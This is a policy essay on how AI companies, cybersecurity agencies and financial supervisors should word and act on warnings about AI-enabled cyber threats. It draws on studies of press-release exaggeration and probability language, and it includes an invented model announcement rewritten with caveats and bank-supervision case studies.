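People who agree that the method should be withheld can still disagree about whether the research should continue. The government asked the companies to pause this work, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. Anthropic and OpenAI argue that they should keep testing their models, because early discovery gives defenders time and slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from finding the same things. They say they have restricted access to the findings and are adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

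The main objection is that organisations cannot check the advice or rank their systems by urgency. Soghoian complained that NIST, which is responsible for civilian standards, had named no algorithms and seemed not to address the private disclosures. He believed that the experts who knew the details had to keep them secret. Everyone else had to rely on conflicting hints. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were at risk. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the warnings and called the migration a strategic priority, not a tactical emergency.

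In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, the cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) looked at which methods the NSA wanted removed and inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and that RSA might do as a stopgap. A bank that believed Valsorda would replace its elliptic curves first and its RSA systems later, while a bank that believed Prince would have no reason to put either first.

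Knowing the algorithm would still not be enough, because "broken" covers attacks of very different severity. Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that P-256, a widely used 256-bit curve, was broken, but he pointed out that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They apply it to any attack that is clearly faster than the design allows. Breaking P-256 should take about 2^128 steps, which would take a million machines, each performing a trillion steps a second, roughly 11 trillion years.

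| Steps needed | Time for this attacker |
|---|---|
| 2^128 | About 11 trillion years |
| 2^100 | About 40,000 years |
| 2^80 | About two weeks |

A cryptographer could fairly call P-256 broken in either of the last two cases, but a bank would have an emergency only if the attack took 2^80 operations. The public could not tell which figure was closer to the truth.

Soghoian fears a rushed upgrade on the scale of the year 2000 repairs, without the years of planning and testing. Rushing costs more and can take important systems down. He also distrusts the NSA, which breaks codes as well as protecting them, and asks whether it already knew of these weaknesses and kept them secret to exploit them. He admits that only people with access to classified information could say. VandeHei's report that the agency went public sooner than the companies expected counts slightly against this suspicion, but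 the government had by then kept the matter private for months.

The case for keeping the method secret is strong, but the case for withholding the names of the algorithms is much weaker. The NSA's guidance did not describe the algorithms on its list as broken, and the agency had not approved any of them for national security systems anyway, so Valsorda's inference could be wrong. But a foreign intelligence service can study that list at least as well as he can. By 4 December, leaving the algorithms unnamed mostly kept the information from hospital and council managers. Official confirmation would have had some disadvantage, since a rival laboratory could then have concentrated its computers on one target with more confidence. But specialists were already discussing P-256 in public, so the benefit to defenders would probably have outweighed that disadvantage, though someone who has seen the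 findings might know a reason to think otherwise.

Secrecy did less harm than it might have because every adviser recommended moving to the post-quantum standards, whether the weakness was in RSA, in elliptic curves or in both. But organisations lacked help in deciding which systems to move first and how much disruption to accept. The lattice research shows that more openness is possible in some cases. Outside cryptographers had two weeks to examine those results and published a judgement of their urgency on the same day. For the secret findings, the nearest equivalent was Whitehouse's assurance that the discovery was valid, and the NCSC had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

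### A bank, a small charity and a defence supplier

A bank could begin preparing without knowing which algorithm was weak. It could list where it used RSA and elliptic curves, ask its suppliers when they would support the new standards, and give priority to connections that outsiders can record and data that must stay secret for many years. Jean-Francois Bobier of Boston Consulting Group told the Amsterdam conference that the transition could cost 2.5 to 5 per cent of one year's IT budget, spread over several years. For a bank that spends £200 million a year on IT, that is £5 million to £10 million in total. Finishing in two years instead of four would double the yearly spending to between £2.5 million and £5 million, but would not by itself increase the total. These sums are modest for a bank, so bringing the work forward was easy to justify.

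An institution that changed the encryption in its payment systems within weeks, without proper tests, would have been overreacting. The official assessment was that customers faced no immediate danger, and a failed upgrade could have stopped them paying for anything. A better response was to practise swapping one encryption method for another, which Michael Osborne of IBM advised organisations to do even though it is painful and costs money. The ability to swap methods, known as cryptographic agility, would also help if somebody later found a practical attack on lattice-based encryption.

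A small charity that uses well-known online services had very little to do. According to Whitehouse, post-quantum encryption already protects about 70 per cent of British internet traffic, and people who use reputable services and devices with automatic updates will get the remaining protection automatically. The charity should have checked that automatic updates were switched on and asked whoever runs its website and donor database what they planned, which might take an afternoon. Paying a consultant for an encryption audit or suspending online donations would have cost far more than the charity could expect to gain.

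Size is an imperfect guide. A charity that shelters dissidents may hold names that a foreign government would like to read in ten years, and foreign governments are the attackers the NSA has in mind. Such a charity should ask its suppliers for dates and move its most sensitive records away from any supplier that cannot give one.

Companies that supply American national security systems had the best reason to change their plans in the same week, because the NSA was addressing them directly. The warning came 30 days before a 1 January deadline under CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved algorithms (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Suppliers' first concern should have been equipment they were about to deliver. A military radio, for example, checks the signature on each update before installing it, and if the old method of checking is built into the hardware,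 engineers may later have to replace the hardware. Delaying a shipment by a few months to avoid that could well be worthwhile.

The company needed a plan and a date for each type of older equipment in service, and it could start with the equipment carrying information that had to stay secret longest. It did not need to switch anything off. The NSA suggested that larger versions of existing algorithms, such as 3,072-bit RSA, might serve as a stopgap where a system could not yet take the new standards. Even the most urgent of the week's official warnings did not ask suppliers to remove working encryption before they had tested a replacement.

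## What announcements and official advice should say

Managers could have misread nearly every statement about encryption in December 2026, though nobody had shown any of those statements to be false. Secrecy was part of the reason, but so was wording, which is easier to change. Researchers have studied whether news reports keep caveats, how readers understand words such as "likely", whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust, and what makes people act on emergency warnings. Few of the participants were managers and none were reading about AI, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to a hospital board.

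### Exaggeration at the source

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the research papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. They counted a claim as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper, for example by saying that wine causes a disease when the researchers had found only that wine drinkers have it more often.

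| Kind of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Claims about causes | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Applying animal research to people | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration that readers blame on journalists was therefore already in the universities' press releases. The comparison cannot prove that journalists copied it, since an exciting topic might lead a press officer and a reporter to exaggerate independently. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the work on 348 releases from 2014 and 2015 in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*. The pattern held for causal claims and for animal research but not for advice. They suspect this was partly because their method counted advice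 as exaggerated if it wasn't in the paper, even a sensible reminder not to eat too much chocolate.

Neither team found that exaggerated releases got significantly more coverage, but the exaggerated releases did better in all six comparisons, by 1 to 12 percentage points. Bratton and colleagues also describe a Dutch study of 129 releases in which exaggerated ones were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. So it is plausible that exaggeration slightly increases coverage.

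*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 312 health press releases, which nine British press offices sent to the researchers just before publication. The researchers randomly assigned the releases to four groups. For one group, they suggested wording the main claims to match the strength of the evidence. For another, they suggested adding an explicit statement about whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the fourth got only a trivial change, such as "drink" for "beverage". The researchers then checked 2,257 news stories.

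The randomised comparison found little difference. Headlines matched the evidence in 56 per cent of stories when the researchers had suggested better wording to the press offices, and in 52 per cent when they had not. Statements about cause appeared in 15 and 10 per cent of stories respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The press offices had rejected many of the suggestions, and had already become more careful in the releases that the researchers left alone.

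The difference was much clearer when Adams and colleagues compared the releases as published. When a release included a statement about cause, 20 per cent of the news stories did too, compared with under 1 per cent when it did not. This comparison was not randomised, but most of the journalists probably got the statement from the release. Suggesting that releases include such a statement did not measurably reduce coverage. Of the releases that received the suggestion, 53 per cent made the news, compared with 56 per cent of the others, though the trial could have missed a loss of about six percentage points.

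Four-fifths of the stories still dropped the caveat. They more often kept caution that was in the main claim. For studies that could show only a correlation, 64 per cent of stories made a suitably cautious main claim when the release did, compared with 34 per cent when it did not. An AI company should therefore put the most important condition of a test into the claim itself. If it writes "The model took over an undefended test network", reporters will find the condition harder to drop than if a note about the network's defences comes six paragraphs later.

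These results probably apply well to journalists writing about AI, who also work from text that somebody supplies. They apply less well to managers who read a company's website directly. An AI company also has less reason than a university to fear that caution will reduce its coverage, since a model like Mythos Preview would have made the news anyway. The researchers measured only what journalists wrote, so the results don't show what readers did in response.

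### What readers take "likely" to mean

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 per cent. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) tested how 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, 60 per cent of them students, interpreted such terms in 13 sentences from or based on the IPCC's 2007 report. In a sentence about past temperatures, a quarter of them thought "very likely" meant less than 70 per cent. Volunteers who could look up the official definitions did only a little better than those who could not.

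Printing the range beside the word helped more, reducing the share of estimates outside the official range from 53 to 41 per cent. The median reading of "very unlikely", which officially means under 10 per cent, fell from 33 to 17 per cent. A reader who takes "very unlikely" to mean one chance in three could easily overreact to a danger that the writer was trying to dismiss. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same drift towards 50 per cent in 24 countries and 17 languages, and the same benefit from adding numbers.

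Professionals misread these words too. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues asked 27 British intelligence analysts what the words meant. Their answers fell within the ranges set by Britain's Defence Intelligence only 56 per cent of the time. When the researchers used ranges based on how 34 Canadian analysts understood the words, the figure rose to 79 per cent. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less. These groups are small, but the results make it doubtful that a hospital manager's experience would prevent the mistake.

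The official definitions also differ. The table compares the IPCC's with those that Ho and colleagues give for the American National Intelligence Council and for Defence Intelligence.

| Phrase | IPCC | American intelligence | British Defence Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 80–95% | 75–85% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 55–80% | 55–70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 20–45% | 15–20% |

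A climate scientist and a British intelligence officer who both follow their rules can never mean the same thing by "very likely".

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, requires intelligence analysts to use the American ranges. It also forbids them to put a probability and a level of confidence in the same sentence. Probability is how likely the event is, and confidence depends on the evidence behind the estimate, so an analyst may be highly confident that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. Analysts must also separate evidence from assumptions, explain how a judgement differs from earlier ones and, where appropriate, name the signs that would change it. The directive cites no experiments in support of these rules, but they suit announcements about AI well because the evidence changes so often.

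A writer in The Cipher Brief, a national security news site, calls the official scale "restrictive and cumbersome" and thinks analysts seldom use it. The same writer calls something "quite unlikely" and adds that this means less than 30 per cent of the time. Giving a number with such a phrase is a good habit, whatever one thinks of the scale.

An estimate of the probability of harm can decide what a manager should do. In the invented hospital example, faster patching was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a serious breach was above about 3.1 per cent, and closing the code only if it was above 18.75 per cent. A company that writes "attackers could soon do this" doesn't help the hospital choose between them. Even a range as wide as 5 to 15 per cent would be enough for the hospital to choose faster patching and leave the code open. Experts who cannot honestly give a range should explain what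 they would need to know to produce one.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often fear that admitting doubt will make readers stop believing them. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people. In the first, participants read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw a single figure, some saw it with a range, and others read that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the figure, on a seven-point scale, was 4.52 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Trust in the people who wrote the report fell only with the vague sentence.

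Across the four experiments, ranges slightly reduced trust in the numbers and made no clear difference to trust in their source. Participants' views on immigration did not change how they responded to uncertainty about migration figures. The researchers then tested three versions of a real article on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers. Adding the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to an unemployment figure of 3.9 per cent did not significantly reduce trust in the figure or in the statisticians. Adding only the word "estimated" did little to make readers think the figure was uncertain, so a company that relies on that word gives readers little warning.

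Stating uncertainty may affect trust differently when the figure is a forecast, such as one about AI, than when it describes the present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested COVID-19 figures on 10,519 people in 12 countries, then compared current with projected deaths in a British sample of 2,309. Ranges had little effect on trust for either current or projected deaths, but vague statements of uncertainty could reduce it. They also cite an earlier study in which people who saw a range for future deaths reported less trust in scientists, so the question is not entirely settled.

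These participants were judging official statistics, which have long track records. A hospital manager has better reason to distrust an AI company's forecast. Showing a range will not remove that distrust, but it probably will not add much to it. The AI Security Institute could have printed the range of about 7 to 65 per cent beside Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts without much risk to its reputation.

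Trust is also a poor substitute for good decisions, and these experiments did not measure how well people decided. In the experiment on salting roads, which did, students who were told the chance of freezing made cheaper decisions than those who got only the recommendation.

### What makes a warning usable

*Communication of emergency public warnings* (Mileti and Sorensen, 1990) reviewed more than 200 studies of warning systems and people's responses to them. It concluded that responses depend greatly on the message and how officials deliver it, including its source, consistency, credibility and accuracy. Recipients' age, gender and experience also matter. The National Academies' *Emergency Alert and Warning Systems* (2018) adds other factors, including the message's length and style and the type of action it recommends. Emergency officials usually state the danger, who is at risk, what those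 people should do and by when, and who is giving the warning.

Researchers in this field often have to interview people after a disaster, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of wording. For example, officials can be more specific about a hurricane that is nearly overhead, but people would flee that hurricane anyway. The evidence that messages matter is strong, but the evidence for any particular wording is weaker than a randomised trial could provide.

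Naming the people at risk may matter even more for AI than for floods, because two hospitals on the same street may run entirely different software, whereas neighboring houses face much the same flood risk. A deadline matters too, because without one staff have to weigh the update against all their other work. The instructions need more detail than those in a flood warning. A family can decide for itself to leave home, but a hospital may need money, a supplier's help and permission to interrupt a service. Officials who write about the same test can easily make their advice more consistent by agreeing, before they send their letters, whether a model is "substantially" or "incrementally" more capable.

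### An alarming announcement, rewritten

An invented AI company publishes this about an invented model called Sable:

> Our new model, Sable, can break into hospital networks. In testing, it took control of an entire hospital system in under an hour without human help. Criminals could have similar tools within months. Every healthcare provider must act now.

Its staff could have written this instead:

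> Sable took over an undefended copy of a hospital network in 4 of 12 attempts. Each time it used flaws in the Medarc image server that the supplier patched in February. It failed in all 12 attempts made with the patches installed. The copy had 40 computers. We gave Sable one employee's password and left out the staff and software that would normally detect an attack. Its successes took between 50 minutes and six hours. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from 10 to 65 per cent without the patches, and from 0 to 26 per cent with them. We have not tested Sable on a defended network, so these results do not show that it could take over a working hospital. Thirty of our employees and one government evaluator can use Sable today. We think it is likely (55 to 80 per cent) that within a year anyone will be able to download a model that can take over the unpatched copy.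 We have low confidence in this estimate, because we based it on only three earlier models. We will raise the estimate if a downloadable model takes over even the first ten computers, and we will publish a revision on 1 June in any case.

The new opening includes "undefended copy" in its main claim because journalists are likely to drop a separate caveat. It also replaces "can" with a count. "Can" is accurate after a single success, so a hospital learns very little from it about how often an attack would work.

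The remedy comes next, in case a colleague forwards only the first paragraph. Repeating the test with the patches installed is the most useful addition, but it also takes the most work. Most capability tests measure how dangerous a model is, while a manager choosing between safeguards needs to know how much each would help. Twelve failures do not prove that the patches make a hospital safe, so the company gives a range for that result too.

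Both phrases were accurate in a narrow sense, but "under an hour" described only the fastest success, and "without human help" left out the password Sable was given. The rewritten version includes the full range of times and what Sable received, so a security engineer can compare the test with the hospital's own network.

The sentence about working hospitals warns readers against a conclusion that many would otherwise draw, because the test network resembled a hospital's and the company chose to mention hospitals. The company should not claim the opposite either, since a model that hasn't been tested against a defended network might still succeed against one. Help Net Security made that mistake about Mythos Preview.

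"Criminals could have similar tools within months" became a forecast that somebody can check, about whether a downloadable model will take over the test network within a year. The original wording was vague because "similar tools" might mean almost anything. Budescu and colleagues advise writers to define an event precisely before giving its probability, because readers may otherwise disagree about the event as well as the number. The company states its confidence in a separate sentence and explains why it is low. It also commits to a date and to one result that would change its mind, which makes an embarrassing forecast harder to forget.

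The advice no longer includes an instruction for every provider to act now. The company knows about its model but doesn't know which hospitals run Medarc, and an agency can find that out.

Some details have to stay secret. If the supplier had not yet patched Medarc, the company should have withheld the product's name until a stated date, because naming it might have helped attackers. It could still have published the number of attempts, the missing defences and the password, because attackers could not have used these to identify the product.

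A company that wants to look powerful has little commercial reason to prefer the second version. University press officers had similar temptations, yet in the trial by Adams and colleagues they accepted about 60 per cent of the suggested caveats and changes to main claims. The offices had volunteered, so they were probably more willing than most. Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2020) report in *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* that overstatement fell after researchers drew attention to it. Other things may have caused the fall, but outsiders could try the same with AI companies by regularly comparing their announcements with the test results.

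### The advice that should go with it

An agency that learned of the Sable results a week or two early could publish its advice on the same day:

> This advice is for hospitals that run the Medarc image server, version 6 or earlier. Other hospitals need not change their plans. Install the February update by 14 March on every Medarc server reachable from the internet, and by 30 April on the rest. If a scanner prevents you from updating a server, disconnect that server from the internet and ask the supplier when a fix will be ready. Do not shut down patient services or withdraw published code because of this announcement. If you know of a serious flaw in your own code, you may hide that code until you have fixed it. This is our first advice on Sable, and it does not change any earlier deadline. We will review it on 1 April, or sooner if anyone attacks a hospital in this way.

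The opening lets most readers stop after two sentences. Agencies may hesitate to tell hospitals without Medarc that they need not act, because they could be blamed if one of them is attacked. But a hospital that spends a week looking for Medarc and doesn't have it has lost a week of useful work. The agency can limit its risk by writing that these hospitals need not change their plans, which is a weaker promise than saying they are safe.

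The advice puts the exposed servers first and gives a date for each group. It also includes a sentence for hospitals that cannot follow the main instruction. Without that sentence, some managers might conscientiously update a scanner and break it, while others might use the scanner as an excuse to do nothing.

Agencies less often tell people what not to do, and none of the experiments on wording tested this. The argument for doing so comes from cases such as NHS England's, where managers may have used the most readily available control. A list of discouraged measures could prevent some such responses, and would give a cautious official something to cite when a superior demands a dramatic step. It could also suggest measures that people hadn't considered, so the agency should mention only those that organisations are already taking or very probably will. The exception for code with a known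 flaw fills the gap in the Government Digital Service's May 2026 guidance.

The last paragraph follows the American intelligence rule about explaining changes. When the NCSC recommended "urgent action in line with NCSC timelines" in December 2026, readers had to compare documents to discover that the dates were the same. The NCSC could have said so in one more sentence. With a review date, managers also know how long to rely on the advice and have a set time to end temporary measures.

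### The case for alarm

Some people who handle warnings professionally would find this advice naive. Art Botterell, a disaster management consultant quoted by Government Technology, says that managing information is different from managing attention, and that emergency managers aren't taught the difference. A board with forty items on its agenda may never reach the paragraph about confidence. This may be why the ministers who wrote to British businesses in April 2026 opened with the danger. The Dutch finding about exaggerated press releases supports this view.

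Careful wording can still be frightening, as in "Sable took over an undefended copy of a hospital network in 4 of 12 attempts." Vague hedging often makes a danger sound smaller than it is. Budescu told the news site SciDev.Net that readers' conservative interpretation of the IPCC's terms could dilute its message. In the Illinois experiment, adding numbers raised the median reading of "very likely" from 86 to 90 per cent. Experts who want people to take a serious danger seriously therefore have good reason to print the figure.

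Exaggerating on purpose is harder to defend, even when the aim is good. An agency might believe that hospitals face a 10 per cent chance of a serious breach this year, and know that half of hospital managers halve any figure it gives them. If it announces 20 per cent, the sceptics arrive at the right figure. But the managers who trust the agency believe 20 per cent, which is above the 18.75 per cent at which closing the code looks worthwhile on its own. If the agency announces 10 per cent, the sceptics believe 5 and the others believe 10. Both groups then have reason to patch faster and neither has reason to close its code. Exaggerating would therefore bring no benefit and would harm the managers who trust the agency.

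The case for exaggeration is strongest when sceptics heavily discount official figures. Managers who divide every figure by five would read 10 per cent as 2, which is too low to justify even the faster patching, and an inflated warning would get them to act. But this works only while the sceptics don't notice the inflation, and they are the readers most likely to check. Confirmation from someone they already trust, such as an engineer at another hospital, would serve the agency better.

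An agency can also get attention through the way it delivers a message, such as by telephoning the person responsible for the server, asking for a reply by Thursday, or sending a minister's letter with an accurate first paragraph. If criminals are already using the Medarc flaw, the agency should leave out ranges and revision dates for now and send two sentences that are alarming but true: "Criminals are attacking Medarc servers today. Install the February update tonight, or disconnect the server."

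## How advice should be turned into decisions

GDS published its guidance on open code and AI 15 days after NHS England ordered its staff to close their open code, and clearer wording would not have made up for the delay. Advice is more likely to influence a decision if it is ready when the news breaks, reaches the person who decides, and comes up again once the alarm has passed. Most proposals for achieving this have not been tested on AI announcements, so much of the evidence comes from floods, surgery and company law.

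### Briefing agencies before an announcement

An agency that first learns about a model from the news needs days to find out which software is at risk. With two weeks' notice, it can do that work in advance, agree on wording with other agencies, and publish advice the morning the model is announced. The outside cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's lattice results in November 2026 had that much notice, and their assessment appeared on the day of the announcement.

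Before announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic also consulted the American cybersecurity agency CISA and privately told senior American officials what the model could do, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, an article by Ovais Rehman Shah, a master's student at Cornell Law School. Regulators elsewhere had to seek information afterwards. CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks that could spread across borders, after the governor of the Bank of England asked. In May the European Central Bank (ECB) was planning to encourage American banks with access to the model to share their findings with European banks without it, according to FStech's *ECB summons bank leaders to urgent meeting on AI-driven cybersecurity risks*.

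Early briefings let the company choose whom to tell and describe the danger in its own way before anyone has checked it. News can also leak, and traders can profit from it. Britain's Office for National Statistics stopped giving ministers an early look at its figures in 2017 to protect public confidence in them. A published rule on which agencies hear first, and how many days ahead, would limit the company's choice. The list of agencies should be shorter when the briefing covers flaws that nobody has fixed.

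A briefing also needs a written record. On 7 April, the day of the Mythos announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called in the heads of five large American banks to warn them. According to Shah, the meeting produced no written record, so the bankers had no document explaining how to respond. Shah proposes that officials send each bank a confidential summary, and that the bank pass it to its board's risk committee and record what it decides.

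Shah's reasons are mainly legal. If criminals later break into one of those banks, a court may have to decide whether its directors ignored a warning that nobody wrote down. The practical reason is that a chief executive who repeats a frightening conversation from memory will probably leave out the caveats. Officials may prefer to leave no record because lawyers can demand documents and a written position limits what they can do later. But a page of notes takes little effort, and without it each bank's lawyers have to guess what the government meant.

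### What financial supervisors told banks after Mythos

Banks are a useful comparison with hospitals because bank supervisors deal with them all year and can demand documents and punish failures. If ongoing supervision produces steadier responses, banks should have responded more steadily in 2026.

British authorities mostly told banks to do existing work faster. On 15 May the FCA, which regulates financial firms' conduct, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They wanted boards to understand the risk, and firms to fix flaws more quickly, check their suppliers and be able to recover from an attack. They added in a note at the end that they did not intend the statement to introduce new expectations.

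The ECB demanded more. *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), a letter of 7 July, gave the chief executives of the banks the ECB supervises directly until 31 October to submit an action plan with resources, responsibilities and dates. Banks were to protect internet-facing systems first and to address without delay any weaknesses that inspectors had already found. Buch, who chairs the ECB's supervisory board, wrote that AI had made existing risks faster and larger but had not created entirely new ones.

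APRA (2026), which supervises banks and insurers in Australia, told them in April to patch promptly and threatened enforcement against any that failed to manage AI risks in proportion to their size. American regulators had set no formal expectations by the end of May, according to *ECB tells banks to speed tech fixes as AI shrinks the clock* (Pape, 2026).

The ECB and the American regulators also relieved banks of some work. Buch postponed an annual IT questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks could concentrate on their defences. Unnamed people told Noonan, Johnson and colleagues (2026, *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock*) that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), another bank supervisor, had paused some cyber examinations of the largest banks. Postponing other work is a good idea for any agency whose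 advice falls on a small technical team. However, an examiner who stays away may miss a weakness just when attackers are getting better at finding it. The same people said examiners were still in touch with the banks.

Supervisors also saw that haste could do harm. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026) includes the judgement that patching could itself put the whole financial system at risk, through errors and outages. Suppose a bank makes 200 changes a month to its systems and one in 500 causes an outage. It will have about five outages a year. If it triples the number of changes and tests each one less carefully, so that one in 250 causes an outage, it will have about 29.

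Over the year the supervisors' language became more urgent, while British banks' formal obligations changed little. In July Bailey (2026), the governor of the Bank of England, told a parliamentary committee that success in simulated tests did not by itself show that a model could reliably attack well-defended targets. Ministers had left out that caveat in April, as had the May statement. *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* (Martin, 2026) reports that by the end of August Bailey, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, was calling this risk the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, gives more sophisticated AI agents and better downloadable models as reasons for greater concern. Yet the practices British regulators issued that month were not binding either, according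 to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

### Whether supervision made banks steadier

Noonan and colleagues report that executives at big American banks were alarmed at first, but that after several weeks of testing, some of the panic had given way to a long list of tasks. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorganChase, said he thought hundreds of the bank's people were working on the problem full time. But these banks could test the model themselves and had the money to act on what they found. A hospital with the same access and several hundred spare engineers might have calmed down just as quickly without a supervisor.

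Financial institutions had also left basic work undone despite years of supervision. The ECB's latest annual review found deficiencies at 92 per cent of lenders, and nearly three-quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). When APRA looked closely at some large Australian institutions in late 2025, it found that their patching was not consistently fast enough for the new threat. In October the FCA warned that firms' existing controls could not keep up (Hodge, 2026, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*). We therefore can't assume that a supervised organisation maintains its servers properly. These findings don't prove that supervision failed, however, because inspectors find weaknesses by looking for them and nobody inspects most hospitals as closely.

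The action plans might eventually provide better evidence. According to the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), dated 9 November, staff were still assessing them, and even a good plan would not show that the servers had been repaired. Outsiders may never see the details. Bailey told Parliament that information about individual firms' defences was confidential. In the United States, the OCC's *Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Handling of Highly Sensitive Information* (2026) describes examiners reading the most sensitive material at the bank instead of transferring it to government computers.

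Researchers with access to supervisors' records could compare patching times at eurozone banks just above and just below €30 billion in assets, the size at which the ECB normally takes over direct supervision. But national supervisors may have sent smaller banks much the same message. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that European authorities were working with national ones to make their expectations consistent. The ECB's system gave each large bank a named recipient for the warning, a deadline and someone who would follow up. NHS England had no equivalent for the GDS guidance.

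### An adviser in the room and a page of reasons

APRA found that bank boards relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries when they considered AI. A technical adviser with nothing to sell could ask what a test measured and whether the organisation runs the software concerned. But senior engineers seem to have been behind NHS England's order, so technical knowledge alone is not enough. The adviser should come from outside the team that would be blamed for a breach, and should have to present at least one less drastic option.

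Expert advisers can also agree too easily. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in 2024, concluded that ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific opinion before the pandemic and had not challenged it enough. Relying on a single adviser could make this worse. Small organisations also have to share advisers, which is cheap in normal times. Twenty councils splitting a cost of £100,000 a year would pay £5,000 each. But after an announcement like Anthropic's, all 20 will call on the same morning, so they need to agree beforehand who gets help first.

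GDS asks teams for a short threat model before they close their code, naming the attacker and the route to harm. The same exercise would be useful before any drastic measure, because managers would have to explain how the measure would stop the attack. For example, a manager who fears the theft of medical records and proposes hiding the code for a web-page template would have trouble explaining how that would protect the records.

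Evidence from surgery suggests that such a step can help, but that making it compulsory may not be enough. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported on eight hospitals around the world that had introduced a short safety checklist for operations. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients. Urbach and colleagues later studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, that had adopted checklists. Deaths there fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Ontario's hospitals started with a lower death rate, so they had less room to improve, but staff may also have ticked the boxes without changing what they did.

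A one-page threat model will probably have little effect if staff write it after their manager has decided. The person who signs the order should read the page before signing, and it should include a cheaper alternative and the reason for rejecting that alternative. Writing the page might take an afternoon, which is too long if attackers are already copying records. In that case, staff should disconnect the system first and write the page within two days.

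### Expiry dates, triggers and later review

An emergency order with an expiry date ends unless somebody decides to continue it. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004, emergency regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones. British governments have hardly tested this arrangement, since they used other laws even for COVID-19. In the United States, which has more experience with expiry dates, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades.

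An expiry date does little if renewal takes only a signature. Each renewal should require a newly written page of reasons that takes account of any new advice. If NHS England's closure had expired every 30 days from 11 May, somebody would have had to justify it again six times by late November, starting four weeks after the GDS guidance. A protection still worth having could lapse because the person responsible is on holiday, so every order needs a deputy and a reminder a week before it expires. Ordinary good practice, such as faster patching, should not expire.

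Organisations can also agree beforehand what will make them act, as aid agencies do with forecasts. In July 2020 the World Food Programme sent about $53 each to more than 20,000 households in Bangladesh when a flood forecast crossed an agreed level, before the water reached its peak. Pople and colleagues found that recipients were 36 per cent less likely to have gone a day without eating than similar households that had missed out. Because the level was agreed in advance, nobody had to spend the last days before the flood arguing about whether it was serious enough to act on.

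A trigger can also fail to go off. In 2016 Malawi had a severe drought, but its drought insurance at first paid nothing, because the model behind it was based on a different kind of maize from the one many farmers had planted. The insurer corrected the model and paid about $8 million, months later than the farmers needed it. Anyone who sets a trigger should therefore let a named person act even when it hasn't gone off, and require that person to give a written reason.

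Forecasters can use flood records to choose a threshold, but there are no comparable records for AI announcements. Shah suggests that officials summon banks when a credible assessment shows a model is well beyond earlier ones, the model has proved effective against software the banks use, and normal channels are inadequate. For a single hospital, the second condition matters most. A serious flaw in software the hospital runs, with no patch available, is a much better trigger than a famous model, and the hospital can check for it in an hour if it keeps a list of its software. It can also agree on a trigger for ending a measure, such as a patch being installed and tested, so that a cautious official can end the measure without having to declare the danger over.

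A review after 90 days, though the exact number is arbitrary, gives the organisation time to install fixes and see new evaluations while people still remember why they acted. In 2013 Tannenbaum and Cerasoli combined 46 sets of results on debriefings and found that debriefings improved performance by about a quarter on average. Many of the participants were teams that repeated similar tasks, so the benefit is likely to be smaller for an agency that faces one such emergency a year. People will write less down if they expect the review to look for someone to blame. Someone who took no part in the decision should lead the review and ask what was reasonable on the first day.

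### Whether expert advice should bind

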